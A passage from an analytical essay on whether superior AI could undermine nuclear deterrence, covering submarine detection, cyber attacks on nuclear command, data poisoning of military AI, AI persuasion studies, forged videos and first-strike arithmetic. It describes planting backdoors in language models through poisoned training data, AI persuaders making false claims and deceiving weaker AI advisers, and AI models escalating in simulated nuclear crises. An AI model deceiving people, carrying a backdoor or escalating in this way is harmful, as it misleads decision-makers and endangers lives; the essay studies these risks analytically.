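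Delaying orders by an hour would help an attacker very little against submarines. In the earlier example, two attack submarines took an average of 63 days to find one missile submarine. At that rate, they have less than a 2% chance of finding it in an extra day and about a 10% chance in an extra week. If five pairs each search for a different missile submarine, the chance that all five succeed within a week is about 1 in 78,000. A short delay would help an attacker that was already following every submarine and needed time to sink them all. Any other attacker would have to block the orders for months, because a submarine can still retaliate if its order arrives three weeks late.

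### Why it is hard to block every order

States send nuclear orders by several routes so that no single failure can stop them. Winter-Levy expects these routes to use different frequencies and different software, and some may not be digital. Hays notes that many core American systems still use analogue equipment, which protects them from some kinds of cyber attack. The United States is now replacing much of it with digital equipment, and the connections between old and new components give attackers more openings.

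Suppose an order can travel by five independent routes, and an attacker has a 90% chance of blocking each one. The chance of blocking all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the order has about a 41% chance of getting through. To have a 95% chance of stopping the order, the attacker would need about a 99% chance of blocking each route.

The calculation changes if all five routes use the same component, because one flaw in it could disable them together. An AI that could study the whole network might find such a flaw that its owners had overlooked, and this is probably the most promising way for superior AI to defeat a well-protected command system. The United States has also concentrated many important facilities around Washington and Colorado Springs, which makes it easier to disrupt several at once. Schneider argues that the structure of a network largely determines what a cyber attack can do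 to it. Central hubs make a network efficient, but they also let an attacker gain more from a single success.

*Cyber Operations and Nuclear Weapons* (Lindsay, 2019) stresses how difficult it is to gain remote access to nuclear command systems. An attacker who gets in must then stay hidden, perhaps for years, in networks that the rival probably guards more carefully than any others. If the rival finds the intrusion, it can fix the flaw that let the attacker in and look for others.

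The rival might also react much more violently. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, warns that a state could mistake spying for a cyber attack, and that malicious software could spread by accident from conventional military systems to nuclear ones. Conventional and nuclear systems are often hard to separate. One American satellite network carries nuclear orders but mostly conventional military traffic, so an intruder interested only in a conventional war could appear to be preparing for a nuclear one.

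Even an attacker with secure access cannot fully test its malware, because switching off part of a rival's nuclear command system could look like the start of a first strike. Winter-Levy says the attacker would have to rehearse on a virtual or physical model, which, like a copy of any closed network, would lack whatever the rival had kept secret. The attacker also cannot use a model of the network to predict how people will react, such as whether an officer whose screen has gone dark will pick up an old telephone.

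The attacker could check some things in advance, such as whether its hidden software still responds, but each check risks discovery. It would not learn whether the whole plan worked until the strike. By then it would be too late to stop, because a ballistic missile cannot be recalled after launch.

This uncertainty may not make leaders as cautious as it should. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied how players in war games used cyber weapons and responded to weaknesses in their own nuclear command systems. They concluded that the greater danger was overconfidence in cyber weapons, which encouraged more aggressive counterforce campaigns. A leader whose AI adviser had been right about everything else might be especially likely to trust an untested attack.

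### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

Some states have prepared for the complete loss of their leaders and communications. In Britain, each new prime minister writes letters of last resort to the captains of the country's four missile submarines. A captain who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter and follows its instructions, which may be to retaliate.

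The public knows that the letters exist but not what they say, since officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office. The full procedure for deciding that Britain has been destroyed is also secret. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one test is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. An attacker who silenced every British transmitter would therefore give the captains a reason to open their letters. To avoid this, the attacker would have to imitate a functioning country for as long as the submarines stayed at sea.

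Russia's equivalent is Perimeter, a Soviet system also known as Dead Hand. Winter-Levy describes it as designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the country's leaders had been killed. But according to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system but built one that left the final decision to a small crew in a deep bunker. The crew could act if the leaders had given permission in advance, contact with them had been lost, and sensors had detected nuclear explosions. It would then launch rockets that would fly over the country, broadcasting launch orders to the surviving missiles.

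In 2011 the commander of Russia's missile forces, Sergei Karakayev, said that Perimeter was still on duty. Outsiders do not know when it is switched on, how large a role people still have in it, or how much Russia has changed it since the Soviet period. Perimeter relies on sensors and radio links, so a cyber attack might disable it. But the attacker would also have to disable the ordinary command system, and would know even less about how Perimeter works than about how that system works.

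Hays has found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything like Britain's letters of last resort. If ground command centres fail, a senior officer on an airborne command post can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. An attacker would therefore also have to stop the aircraft from sending orders.

These arrangements can only fire weapons that have survived. A letter is useless on a sunken submarine, and Perimeter's rockets cannot launch a destroyed missile. But the arrangements make it very risky to attack the command system while leaving the weapons intact.

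### A threat that cannot be revealed

Suppose a state overcomes all these obstacles and gains a reliable way to disable its rival's nuclear weapons. Gartzke and Lindsay argue that the rival still probably would not give in, because it would not know that its position had changed.

Cyber weapons are hard to use as threats because they depend on secrecy. An attacker who reveals enough to prove that it can disable a command system also reveals enough for the rival to repair it, and a vaguer threat sounds just like a bluff. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software makers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. Nuclear weapons are good for making threats because a state can show them off without making them much less effective. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square, and this did not help the United States to stop them.

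In a hypothetical crisis, each side values winning at 20, and nuclear retaliation would be a loss of 100 for the attacker. The attacker believes its secret weapon has cut the chance of retaliation to 10%, so it expects a loss of 10, which is less than the 20 it could gain, and it stands firm. The rival, unaware of the weapon, thinks retaliation would be certain. It expects the attacker to back down to avoid a loss of 100, so it stands firm too. Each side is acting sensibly on what it knows, and the result may be a nuclear war.

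A secret advantage over a command system helps a state that is willing to start a nuclear war, but does little for one that wants to win without fighting. This weakens the idea that a lead in AI would let one state dictate to another. Gartzke and Lindsay consider secret attacks more dangerous than ones the victim notices. A victim that discovers its weakness might panic and fire, but it might also compromise.

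Gartzke and Lindsay allow for exceptions, such as an attacker that had hidden devices in hardware the rival could not reach and replace before the crisis was over. Superior AI could add another, since an attacker that knew of many flaws in the rival's systems could reveal one and still have others to use. But the rival could protect itself without finding the other flaws. After a demonstration, it could send more submarines to sea, disperse its launchers and give its commanders authority to fire if they lost contact. To work, a demonstration would have to be convincing enough to frighten the rival but leave it no time to take these steps.

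### Tampering with military AI

As armed forces adopt AI, an attacker may be able to corrupt the systems that analyse their information. One method is data poisoning, or adding documents to a model's training data to plant a backdoor. A similar backdoor could make an image classifier ignore a marked vehicle. A model with a backdoor could pass ordinary tests and fail only when the attacker wanted it to.

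*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on poisoning a language model during its initial training, run by researchers from Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions. The number of poisoned documents needed stayed almost the same however much training data there was, though the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The number needed also stayed almost the same in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a particular job.

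This makes poisoning a more serious threat to large models, but it doesn't show that an attacker could control a military command system. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and leading models are much larger. The attacker's documents would have to get into the rival's training data, and the backdoor would have to survive any later training and tests. The attacker would then need a way to send the triggering input into a closed network, and the model's answer would have to change what somebody did.

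Poisoning also takes time, even though it needs no new weapon. A state that gained superior AI tomorrow could not poison a model that its rival had already trained. It would have to wait for the rival to train another model and for the rival's armed forces to adopt it. The process may be quicker if the rival steals or copies the leading state's own model, since it could copy a backdoor along with it.

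A company that supplies a model can disable or subvert systems that rely on it much more easily, because it can change or withdraw the model. This possibility was central to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in 2026. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use the company's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk. It argued that Anthropic might "pull the plug" at any time because of its views, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

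Axios reported in August that a judge had blocked the designation, but that Anthropic was still fighting a second one, made under a different law, in a federal appeals court. The dispute is about what a supplier could do and is not evidence that any supplier has sabotaged a military model. It does suggest that sabotage by a supplier would rarely work against a great power. If the Pentagon will not trust an American company, Russia and China are unlikely to let one run their command systems. Smaller states that have to buy their AI from abroad are more exposed.

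### How far AI has entered military command

An attacker can corrupt only the AI that its rival uses, and there is little public evidence of AI at the centre of nuclear command. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into its nuclear command system or its formal procedures for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons. Hays wrote in January 2026 that the United States had not explicitly decided to use AI at the critical decision points. In November 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. China's 2025 white paper on arms control returned to a vaguer promise of human control over "relevant weapon systems".

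AI is more common in the systems that support nuclear command, such as early warning. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, although the Pentagon is working on AI to protect the nuclear command system from cyber attack. Saalman's survey, which relies partly on technical and media reports, finds AI in Chinese radars and early warning platforms. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes American work on software that distinguishes real missiles from false tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats.

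Conventional forces have gone much further. The United States used AI to analyse intelligence and identify possible targets in the 2026 war with Iran, which made targeting much faster. Agahi cites the 28 February strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, as a warning against relying on AI assessments without properly checking the intelligence behind them. An army too rushed to catch mistakes in its intelligence may also miss deliberate deception.

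These conventional systems could pass false information to nuclear leaders. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) reports that AI already supports intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting in parts of the nuclear enterprise. Shanahan worries that leaders may not know AI has shaped what they are told, and that people under pressure tend to trust machines too much. An attacker might therefore influence a nuclear decision by corrupting an intelligence summary, without touching the launch system. But it would be hard to predict how leaders would respond, especially if their radars and satellites contradicted the summary.

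## Can AI persuasion make a rival yield?

AI can change many people's stated opinions in a ten-minute conversation, but nobody has shown that it could make the leaders of a nuclear power give way on something they care about. It is more plausible that propaganda could slowly prepare a country to accept a series of small losses. Forged messages could work faster, but they are more likely to cause a war than a surrender.

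Persuasion would rely almost entirely on software, because phones, social networks and news sites already connect an attacker to the people it wants to influence. If a rival decided not to fight, the attacker also would not have to find its missiles, since they would go unused.

### From a changed belief to a military result

Discussions of AI persuasion often run together three different targets: a whole population, its elite, and the few people who decide on war.

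To win over a democracy's public, a campaign has to reach voters, change their minds and keep them changed until the next election. The voters then have to elect a government that refuses to fight. This could take years and fail at any step. In an autocracy, the public cannot vote the government out, so the campaign would have to produce something like mass protests or desertion from the army.

The elite includes legislators, generals, senior officials and newspaper editors. There are far fewer of them than ordinary citizens, and leaders listen to them. If enough of them came to believe that a war over some territory was unwinnable, they might spend less on preparing for it and advise against fighting it. A leader can still ignore this advice or replace the people who give it.

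Persuading the people who decide on war could have a military effect within minutes, because they would only have to withhold an order. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. But an enemy has few ways to talk to a president, who hears most things through aides and intelligence agencies.

### What the experiments found

Almost all the evidence concerns members of the public. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, for nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with a control group. One version of OpenAI's GPT-4o shifted people's ratings by about 12 points.

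The models persuaded people best when the researchers told them to use facts and evidence. Models given that instruction moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point, which is some evidence against the idea that AI will win by finding each person's psychological weaknesses.

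The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. When GPT-4o was told to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of methods would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26, but that about 30% of its claims would be false. The false claims themselves did not seem to help, since a model told to invent information was no more persuasive than one told to use real facts.

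In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots that argued for a candidate shortly before national elections. More than 2,300 people took part in the United States, 1,500 in Canada and 2,100 in Poland, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. On a 100-point scale, the chatbots moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards Harris and Harris supporters 2.3 points towards Trump. The effects were about three times as large in Canada and Poland. When the chatbots could not cite facts, the effects fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland.

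The Star's *Studies* (2025) reports that David Rand, one of the study's senior authors, said roughly one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched their vote. The detailed Canadian results are more modest, with one conversation raising the share of people intending to vote for the chatbot's candidate by 5 points for Mark Carney and 7 for Pierre Poilievre. The difference reached 8 to 10 points only between people who had talked to opposing chatbots. Still, 5 points is a lot for one conversation, given that *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one point.

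Newer models have beaten expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people who competed against the AI in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI's average.

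The AI seems to have won largely because it wrote more and faster. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to replies of human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it.

When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a state could hold one such conversation with a tenth of a rival's population, it would move average opinion by about 1.3 points at first and 0.2 by the follow-up. The state would have to keep repeating the conversations to maintain the initial shift.

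A change of opinion is also a weak predictor of what someone will do. In Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, 14,779 British adults talked to AI models about real petitions. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the approaches that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause. Propaganda might therefore do more to mobilize a rival's existing peace movement than to convert supporters of a war, although signing a petition is much easier than refusing to serve in the army.

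All these experiments paid people to have a political conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested something closer to a covert campaign. The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot, let people get used to it for four weeks, and then randomly divided 3,160 users into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation.

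The covert arguments moved opinions by only 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's views vary). A single open conversation about the policy moved another group's opinions by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about a specific payment, the covert arguments had an effect of 1 percentage point and the open conversation had an effect of 21.

One reason was that the subject rarely came up. After five weeks only a third of users had seen any mention of it, and the figure reached 60% only because the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot's home page. Lack of exposure can't fully explain the small effect, though, because even if all of it came from the 60% who saw the arguments, it would average only about 0.057 standard deviations among them. A passing remark probably persuades far less than a proper argument, which is hard to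 hide.

### Would leaders respond in the same way?

The survey participants were giving opinions on policies they did not control and lost nothing by changing their minds, so an average shift of 12 points does not translate into a 12% chance that a leader will give way. A leader in a crisis could lose a war, and perhaps power, by believing the wrong argument, and has officials whose job is to argue back. In the experiment with debaters, the experts were the persuaders, and their audience was ordinary survey participants. The AI's lead over humans was somewhat smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0, but neither figure is much evidence of how well AI would persuade a general.

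Even if the results did carry over to leaders, an attacker could not count on persuading them. In the same experiment, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. Suppose seven hostile members of a war council each had a 48% chance of being persuaded, independently of the others. The attacker would have about a 46% chance of persuading a majority and a 0.6% chance of persuading all seven.

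An enemy also has an obvious motive for its message. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's economic misconceptions when they thought it was politically biased. A leader would presumably be even warier of a rival state's AI. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani doubted that an American president would unquestioningly believe his own country's AI if it claimed to know where all of China's nuclear weapons were. A Chinese leader hearing the same claim from Washington would have more reason to suspect a bluff.

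The experiments do not rule out much stronger persuasion, because they tested public models, mostly in a single text conversation. A superior AI might study one leader for months and work through people the leader trusts, so that the argument never seemed to come from an enemy. Human spies and lobbyists already try to do this, and AI could help them choose whom to approach and what to say. They would still need to gain access to those people, which takes time and can fail.

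### Small demands that never justify a war

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, makes the strongest case for persuasion as a route to dominance. It describes a state with a large AI lead that makes one limited demand after another, a method often called salami slicing. Meanwhile, the state's propaganda convinces the rival's elite that resistance would fail, and its plausibly deniable sabotage slows the rival's industry and military research. This scenario, which doesn't require anyone to talk a leader into surrender, resembles the conquest by propaganda that Amodei describes.

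A simple example shows why the method could work. Suppose the rival loses 5 by giving in to a small demand, while refusing carries a 10% chance of a nuclear war in which it would lose 100. Refusing therefore carries an expected loss of 10, so the rival gives in. After ten such demands, it has lost 50. If the attacker had demanded everything at once, the rival would have refused, because it would have lost 50 by giving in, compared with an expected loss of 10 from refusing.

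But a rival that expects nine more demands should refuse the first, because it is deciding whether to lose 50 in total. The attacker therefore has to make each demand look like the final one, and better propaganda could help most with this. The attacker could use it to justify each demand differently, or to encourage people in the rival country who want to believe that the crisis is over.

The attacker also cannot tell which demand will start a nuclear war. The essay acknowledges that a leader may endure a great deal of pain and then overreact to a minor insult, depending on domestic politics or personal honour. If each demand has a 3% chance of starting a nuclear war, 20 demands have a 46% chance of starting one. To keep the total risk below 5%, the attacker would have to keep each demand's risk below about 1 in 390. A superior AI might predict leaders better than any human adviser, but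 great powers have never fought a nuclear war, so it would have no past cases against which to check such a small estimate.

Deniability also undermines coercion, because a state that doesn't know who is sabotaging its factories doesn't know what to concede to make the sabotage stop. Secret sabotage could still wear a rival down, but an attacker that wants to coerce the rival has to make its demand openly. Even with open demands, cyber attacks have rarely coerced anyone.

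The method also requires more than software. In the essay's main example, the United States uses its AI lead to build overwhelming conventional forces, then uses propaganda to persuade China's elite that a war over Taiwan would end in humiliating defeat. Those forces have to be physically built, and without them the propaganda would have to persuade Chinese generals of something their own intelligence contradicted. The essay compares this kind of pressure to the decades-long arms race that contributed to the Soviet collapse.

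Rivals can also keep much of the propaganda out. China blocks most large Western social networks, and Russia blocked Facebook and Instagram in 2022. Neither would let an American company supply the chatbot its officials use every day, and Velez and colleagues achieved little even with complete control of the chatbot. An attacker could use fake accounts on domestic platforms, private messages or broadcasts from abroad, but would struggle to hold the long conversations that worked best in the experiments. Democracies are easier to reach, so if China led in AI, it could probably use propaganda against the United States more effectively than the United States could against China.

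### Can leaders use their own AI to check what they hear?

Leaders can ask their own AI to check an argument before they act on it. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* tentatively predicts that a highly persuasive AI would be very effective at persuading someone without such help, but that an AI adviser would prevent the worst manipulation. The leader would trust the adviser more than the persuasive AI, and the adviser would have the advantage of arguing for the truth.

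The adviser might not need to be nearly as capable as the attacker's AI. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, each tenfold increase in the computing used to train a model added only about 1.6 points of persuasion. If that trend continued, a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing would gain less than 5 points. In the same experiments, a small open model became about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o when it generated at least 12 replies at each turn and a second model picked the most persuasive. But these results concern persuading the public, and an AI's ability to deceive a weaker AI might grow much faster.

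An adviser can do its job without winning the argument or catching every lie. In the experiment with debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. If 12 of them were false and a weak adviser caught 80% of those, it would expose nine or ten, which should be enough to make the leader distrust the source. Unaided people can't be relied on to notice the deception, because participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false.

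A much stronger AI would adapt by leaving out anything the adviser could refute. It could choose facts that were true but misleading, or make claims about secret weapons that nobody outside the attacking state could check. If the adviser were a model that anyone could download, the attacker could rehearse on an identical copy until it found arguments that the model accepted. The attacker might also have planted a backdoor in the adviser during training.

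The adviser's supposed advantage of arguing for the truth disappears when the truth favours the attacker. If the rival really would lose a conventional war, an honest adviser would say so, and propaganda making the same claim could withstand any amount of checking. But the rival would then be yielding to the attacker's actual power, and the persuasion would only have made it yield sooner.

A weaker state can defend itself without AI. Its leaders can refuse to talk to the attacker's AI, or accept only short written messages and discuss them for a day. Limiting the AI to human speed and length removed its advantage over coached debaters, so a slow exchange might remove much of a superior AI's advantage too. A leader with ten minutes to decide can't slow the exchange this way, but an attacker would also find it hard to deliver a long, detailed argument in that time.

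These defences are harder for some states than others. The essay predicts that China will protect itself, because it has its own AI industry. It describes Russia as almost unable to compete in AI, so Russia might have to use Chinese models. Russia's leaders would then have to trust China's advice about a crisis in which China had its own interests. The smaller nuclear powers might face the same problem with fewer alternatives.

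AI advisers could also make leaders less willing to yield. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three AI models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, although some reduced the level of violence, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than compliance. This is weak evidence about what the models would advise a real government to do, because they were playing to win a game. Their behaviour also depended heavily on the scenario. GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a deadline but 75% of those with one, partly because it became much more aggressive when time was running out. If an attacker set an ultimatum to frighten its rival, the rival's AI might give bolder advice than the attacker expected.

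### Forged speeches and videos

AI can produce a convincing video of a president announcing a surrender or a recording of a general ordering an attack. Unlike false data in a warning system, a forgery can reach leaders through television or social media without anyone breaking into a military network.

A forged surrender is difficult to exploit because many people have to keep believing it. In March 2022 a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Zelensky soon posted a real video denying it, and the army kept fighting. The fake was crude, but he could have denied a perfect one too. Officers can also check an unexpected order with their superiors, and nuclear crews need valid codes.

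A forged threat needs to deceive only a few people for a short time. Suppose a fake recording convinces a government for 20 minutes that its rival has decided to attack. The government could withdraw a request for talks after discovering the fraud, but it could not take back a missile launch. In a crisis, a forged threat is also easier to believe than a forged surrender, because leaders already fear an attack and have little time to check.

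Leaders have been fooled by simple deceptions that needed no AI. In December 2016 Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read a false news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. His first response was to threaten Israel back, writing on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear state too. Nothing came of it, partly because the two countries were not in a crisis.

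Better forgeries would also make genuine evidence less useful. A leader who sees a real video of a rival calling for calm may dismiss it as a fake, and a leader caught preparing an attack can claim the evidence is forged. Governments can protect themselves by agreeing in advance on channels and codes for crisis messages. The hotline between Washington and Moscow has carried written messages since it opened in 1963, so a cloned voice would not be enough to impersonate either leader on it.

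Forgery would be most useful to an attacker that was already about to strike. If a false reassurance kept a rival's mobile launchers at their bases for an extra half hour, the attacker would not care that everyone discovered the fraud soon afterwards.

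## How certain must an attacker be before striking?

An attacker would have to be almost certain of destroying each weapon to be reasonably sure of destroying them all. How sure it needs to be overall depends on what it hopes to win, how much retaliation would hurt, and what it expects to happen if it waits.

### From one target to all of them

Suppose an attacker's AI gives it a 95% chance of finding each of a rival's 10 submarines and a 99% chance of finding each of its 100 mobile launchers. These odds are far better than the United States and Israel managed against Iran's launchers. If the chances are independent, the attacker finds

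- all 10 submarines with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60
- all 100 launchers with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37
- everything with probability 0.60 × 0.37, or about 0.22.

On average the attacker would miss only one launcher and half a submarine, but there is a 78% chance that it would miss at least one of them. To have a 95% chance of finding all 110 launchers and submarines, its chance of missing each one would have to be no more than about 1 in 2,100.

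The attacker must also destroy what it finds, along with the silos. Lieber and Press estimate in their Belfer Center summary that a single American submarine-launched warhead has about a 90% chance of destroying a hardened silo, up from about 9% in 1985. Two warheads per silo would raise this to 99% if their failures were independent. An attacker using 400 warheads against 200 silos would then have a 13% chance of destroying them all.

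In practice, failures often share a cause. *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack* (Bunn and Tsipis, 1983) considers a Soviet attack on 1,000 American silos with 2,000 warheads. If each warhead misses by its own random amount, the errors largely average out and the overall result is very predictable. But if the planners have mapped a whole missile field slightly in the wrong place, every warhead aimed at that field misses in the same direction, and the error does not average out.

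Shared errors do the most harm when an attacker relies on backups. If whatever defeats the first warhead also defeats the second, two warheads are no better than one, and about 20 of the 200 silos survive instead of 2. AI could introduce such errors if one program interpreted the data from every sensor. A new type of decoy that fooled the program could hide dozens of launchers at once.

A shared breakthrough has the opposite effect. Suppose the AI finds submarines by reading the rival's patrol orders on a hacked network, a method that works for all ten or for none. If the chance of finding each submarine is still 95%, the chance of finding all ten is also 95%, up from 60%. If a similar breakthrough has a 99% chance of exposing all the launchers, the chance of finding everything rises from 22% to about 94%. A single discovery of this kind would therefore be much more dangerous than a general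 improvement in searching, although the whole submarine force would survive if the method failed.

### How large the prize must be

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives a formula for when a first strike pays. Let p be the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D the damage from retaliation if it fails, I the cost of the attack itself and V the value of winning. The attacker gains V with probability p, loses D with probability 1 − p, and pays I either way. If waiting would cost it nothing, a strike pays only if

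V > (I + (1 − p)D) ÷ p

The table sets I at 1 and D at 100.

| Chance of preventing retaliation | Prize needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| 22% | 359 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 95% | 6.3 |
| 99% | 2.0 |

With a 22% chance of success, an attacker would need a prize worth more than three times what it would lose in a nuclear retaliation, and it is hard to imagine a government winning anything worth that much. In the crisis described earlier, each side valued winning at 20 and would lose 100 in a retaliation, so an attacker would need about an 84% chance of success.

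The most important thing missing from this formula is the cost of waiting. Tan sets it at about zero because a state with a secure second strike can stay safe by doing nothing. But a state may expect to be worse off if it waits, for example because it thinks its rival is about to attack. If waiting would cost it W, a strike pays if

V > (I + (1 − p)D − W) ÷ p

If winning is worth 20 and waiting means losing 40, the attacker needs only about a 51% chance of success, rather than 84%. A leader who believes war is coming anyway might therefore accept odds that would otherwise seem reckless.

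Tan mainly studies the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Tan assumes that a failed AGI would ruin both competitors, whichever of them built it, so waiting offers no protection. The damage therefore cancels out when a competitor compares racing with waiting, and one with a 50% chance of success needs a prize of only 2, however severe the damage. A nuclear standoff differs because a state that does not attack can usually expect to survive.

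In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy pointed out that states know what nuclear war looks like but are much less sure how bad life would be after a rival won the AI race. This should make them more reluctant to strike. An attacker can also benefit from waiting. If another year of AI progress would raise the chance of success from 50% to 95%, the prize needed to justify a strike would fall from 102 to about 6, provided the rival did not use the year to protect itself.

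### Would a few surviving warheads be enough to deter?

The formula treats retaliation as all or nothing, assuming that one surviving warhead does as much damage as 300. Nuclear strategists disagree about how realistic this is. According to Winter-Levy, most academics think destroying 90% of Russia's or China's weapons would achieve little, because the other 10% would still devastate the United States. American governments have long favoured damage limitation, which means destroying enough weapons to reduce the harm from retaliation. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty.

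The rival idea is assured destruction, the ability to inflict a set level of damage even after suffering a first strike. In the early 1960s the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, put that level at 20–25% of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. Glaser and Fetter (2016) explain that he chose it because extra American warheads would add little destruction beyond that point, not because of how much loss Soviet leaders would tolerate. Officials calculated that 200 one-megaton warheads would be enough, but they left out fires. According to later estimates that included fires, about 70 such warheads could kill a fifth of the Soviet population, and 40 could kill a fifth of the American population.

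By that standard, the United States could once have limited the damage from China. In 2016 China had about 45 missiles that could reach American cities, together about as destructive as 45 to 90 one-megaton warheads. Destroying about half of those missiles would have left China below McNamara's threshold. But the remaining half might still have killed a tenth of all Americans, which few presidents would regard as a success. China's arsenal has since grown to about 600 warheads, according to *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*. Destroying 90% of them would leave 60, although not all of those could reach the United States.

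Glaser and Fetter advise against pursuing damage limitation against China. They expect Chinese mobile missiles to defeat it eventually, but they mainly argue that it would be worth little even if it worked, because the United States and its Asian allies can deter a Chinese invasion with conventional forces, and because threatening China's nuclear weapons would give both sides reasons to fire early in a crisis. Green and Long reply that damage limitation is much more feasible than Glaser and Fetter think, and that it could make a vital contribution to American strategy. Supporters hope, for example, that an ally will trust an American promise of nuclear protection more if the United States would lose fewer cities by keeping it.

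Superior AI strengthens Green and Long's case that a strike is feasible, since better searching would let an attacker destroy more weapons even if it never found them all. It does less to show that the strike would be worthwhile. A submarine may carry dozens of warheads while a launcher may carry only one, so an attacker that destroyed 99 of 100 launchers but missed one submarine could still lose many cities.

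Damage limitation is most tempting when leaders think a nuclear war is about to start anyway. *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (Kaysen, 1961), a secret memorandum by a White House adviser, sketched an American first strike during the Berlin crisis. The existing war plan was expected to kill 54% of the Soviet population if the United States used its full force. Kaysen suggested sending 55 bombers in at low altitude to hit 88 bomber bases and missile aiming points, and assumed that 41 of the bombers would reach their targets. He thought the first raid would probably kill not much more than 500,000 people.

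Kaysen called his allowance for lost bombers "quite arbitrary" and admitted that some Soviet forces might escape however well the crews flew. But he argued that the president might have to choose between this raid and the much larger plan, rather than between attack and peace. The United States would hold back most of its weapons, hoping that the threat to Soviet cities would stop the surviving Soviet forces from firing at American cities.

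Any attacker that expects to miss some weapons has to hope that the victim won't use them. In the crises that Payne simulated with AI models, the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear-level actions. Human leaders might behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a state that has just lost most of its arsenal will hold back the rest.

### A strike that nobody can rehearse

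An attacker can test its missiles, sensors and software separately, but it cannot test the whole strike beforehand. It gets one attempt, in which thousands of steps must work at once against an enemy trying to stop them.

Even parts of an attack can go badly wrong the first time someone tests them. In late 1948 General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the American nuclear bomber force, and ordered a simulated attack. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the American nuclear monopoly, reports that no crew hit its target. Over 303 practice runs, half the bombs would have landed more than 3 km from the target, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy it.

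Missile tests are more reliable but still differ from war. When Bunn and Tsipis wrote, the United States typically flight-tested a new intercontinental missile 25 to 30 times, then 5 to 10 times a year. The test warheads came down over a Pacific lagoon with some of the calmest weather in the world. Most Soviet tests covered 6,500 km, although many wartime flights would have been nearly 10,000 km. Nobody had ever exposed a missile silo to a nuclear explosion, so even the Americans could only estimate how much their own silos could withstand.

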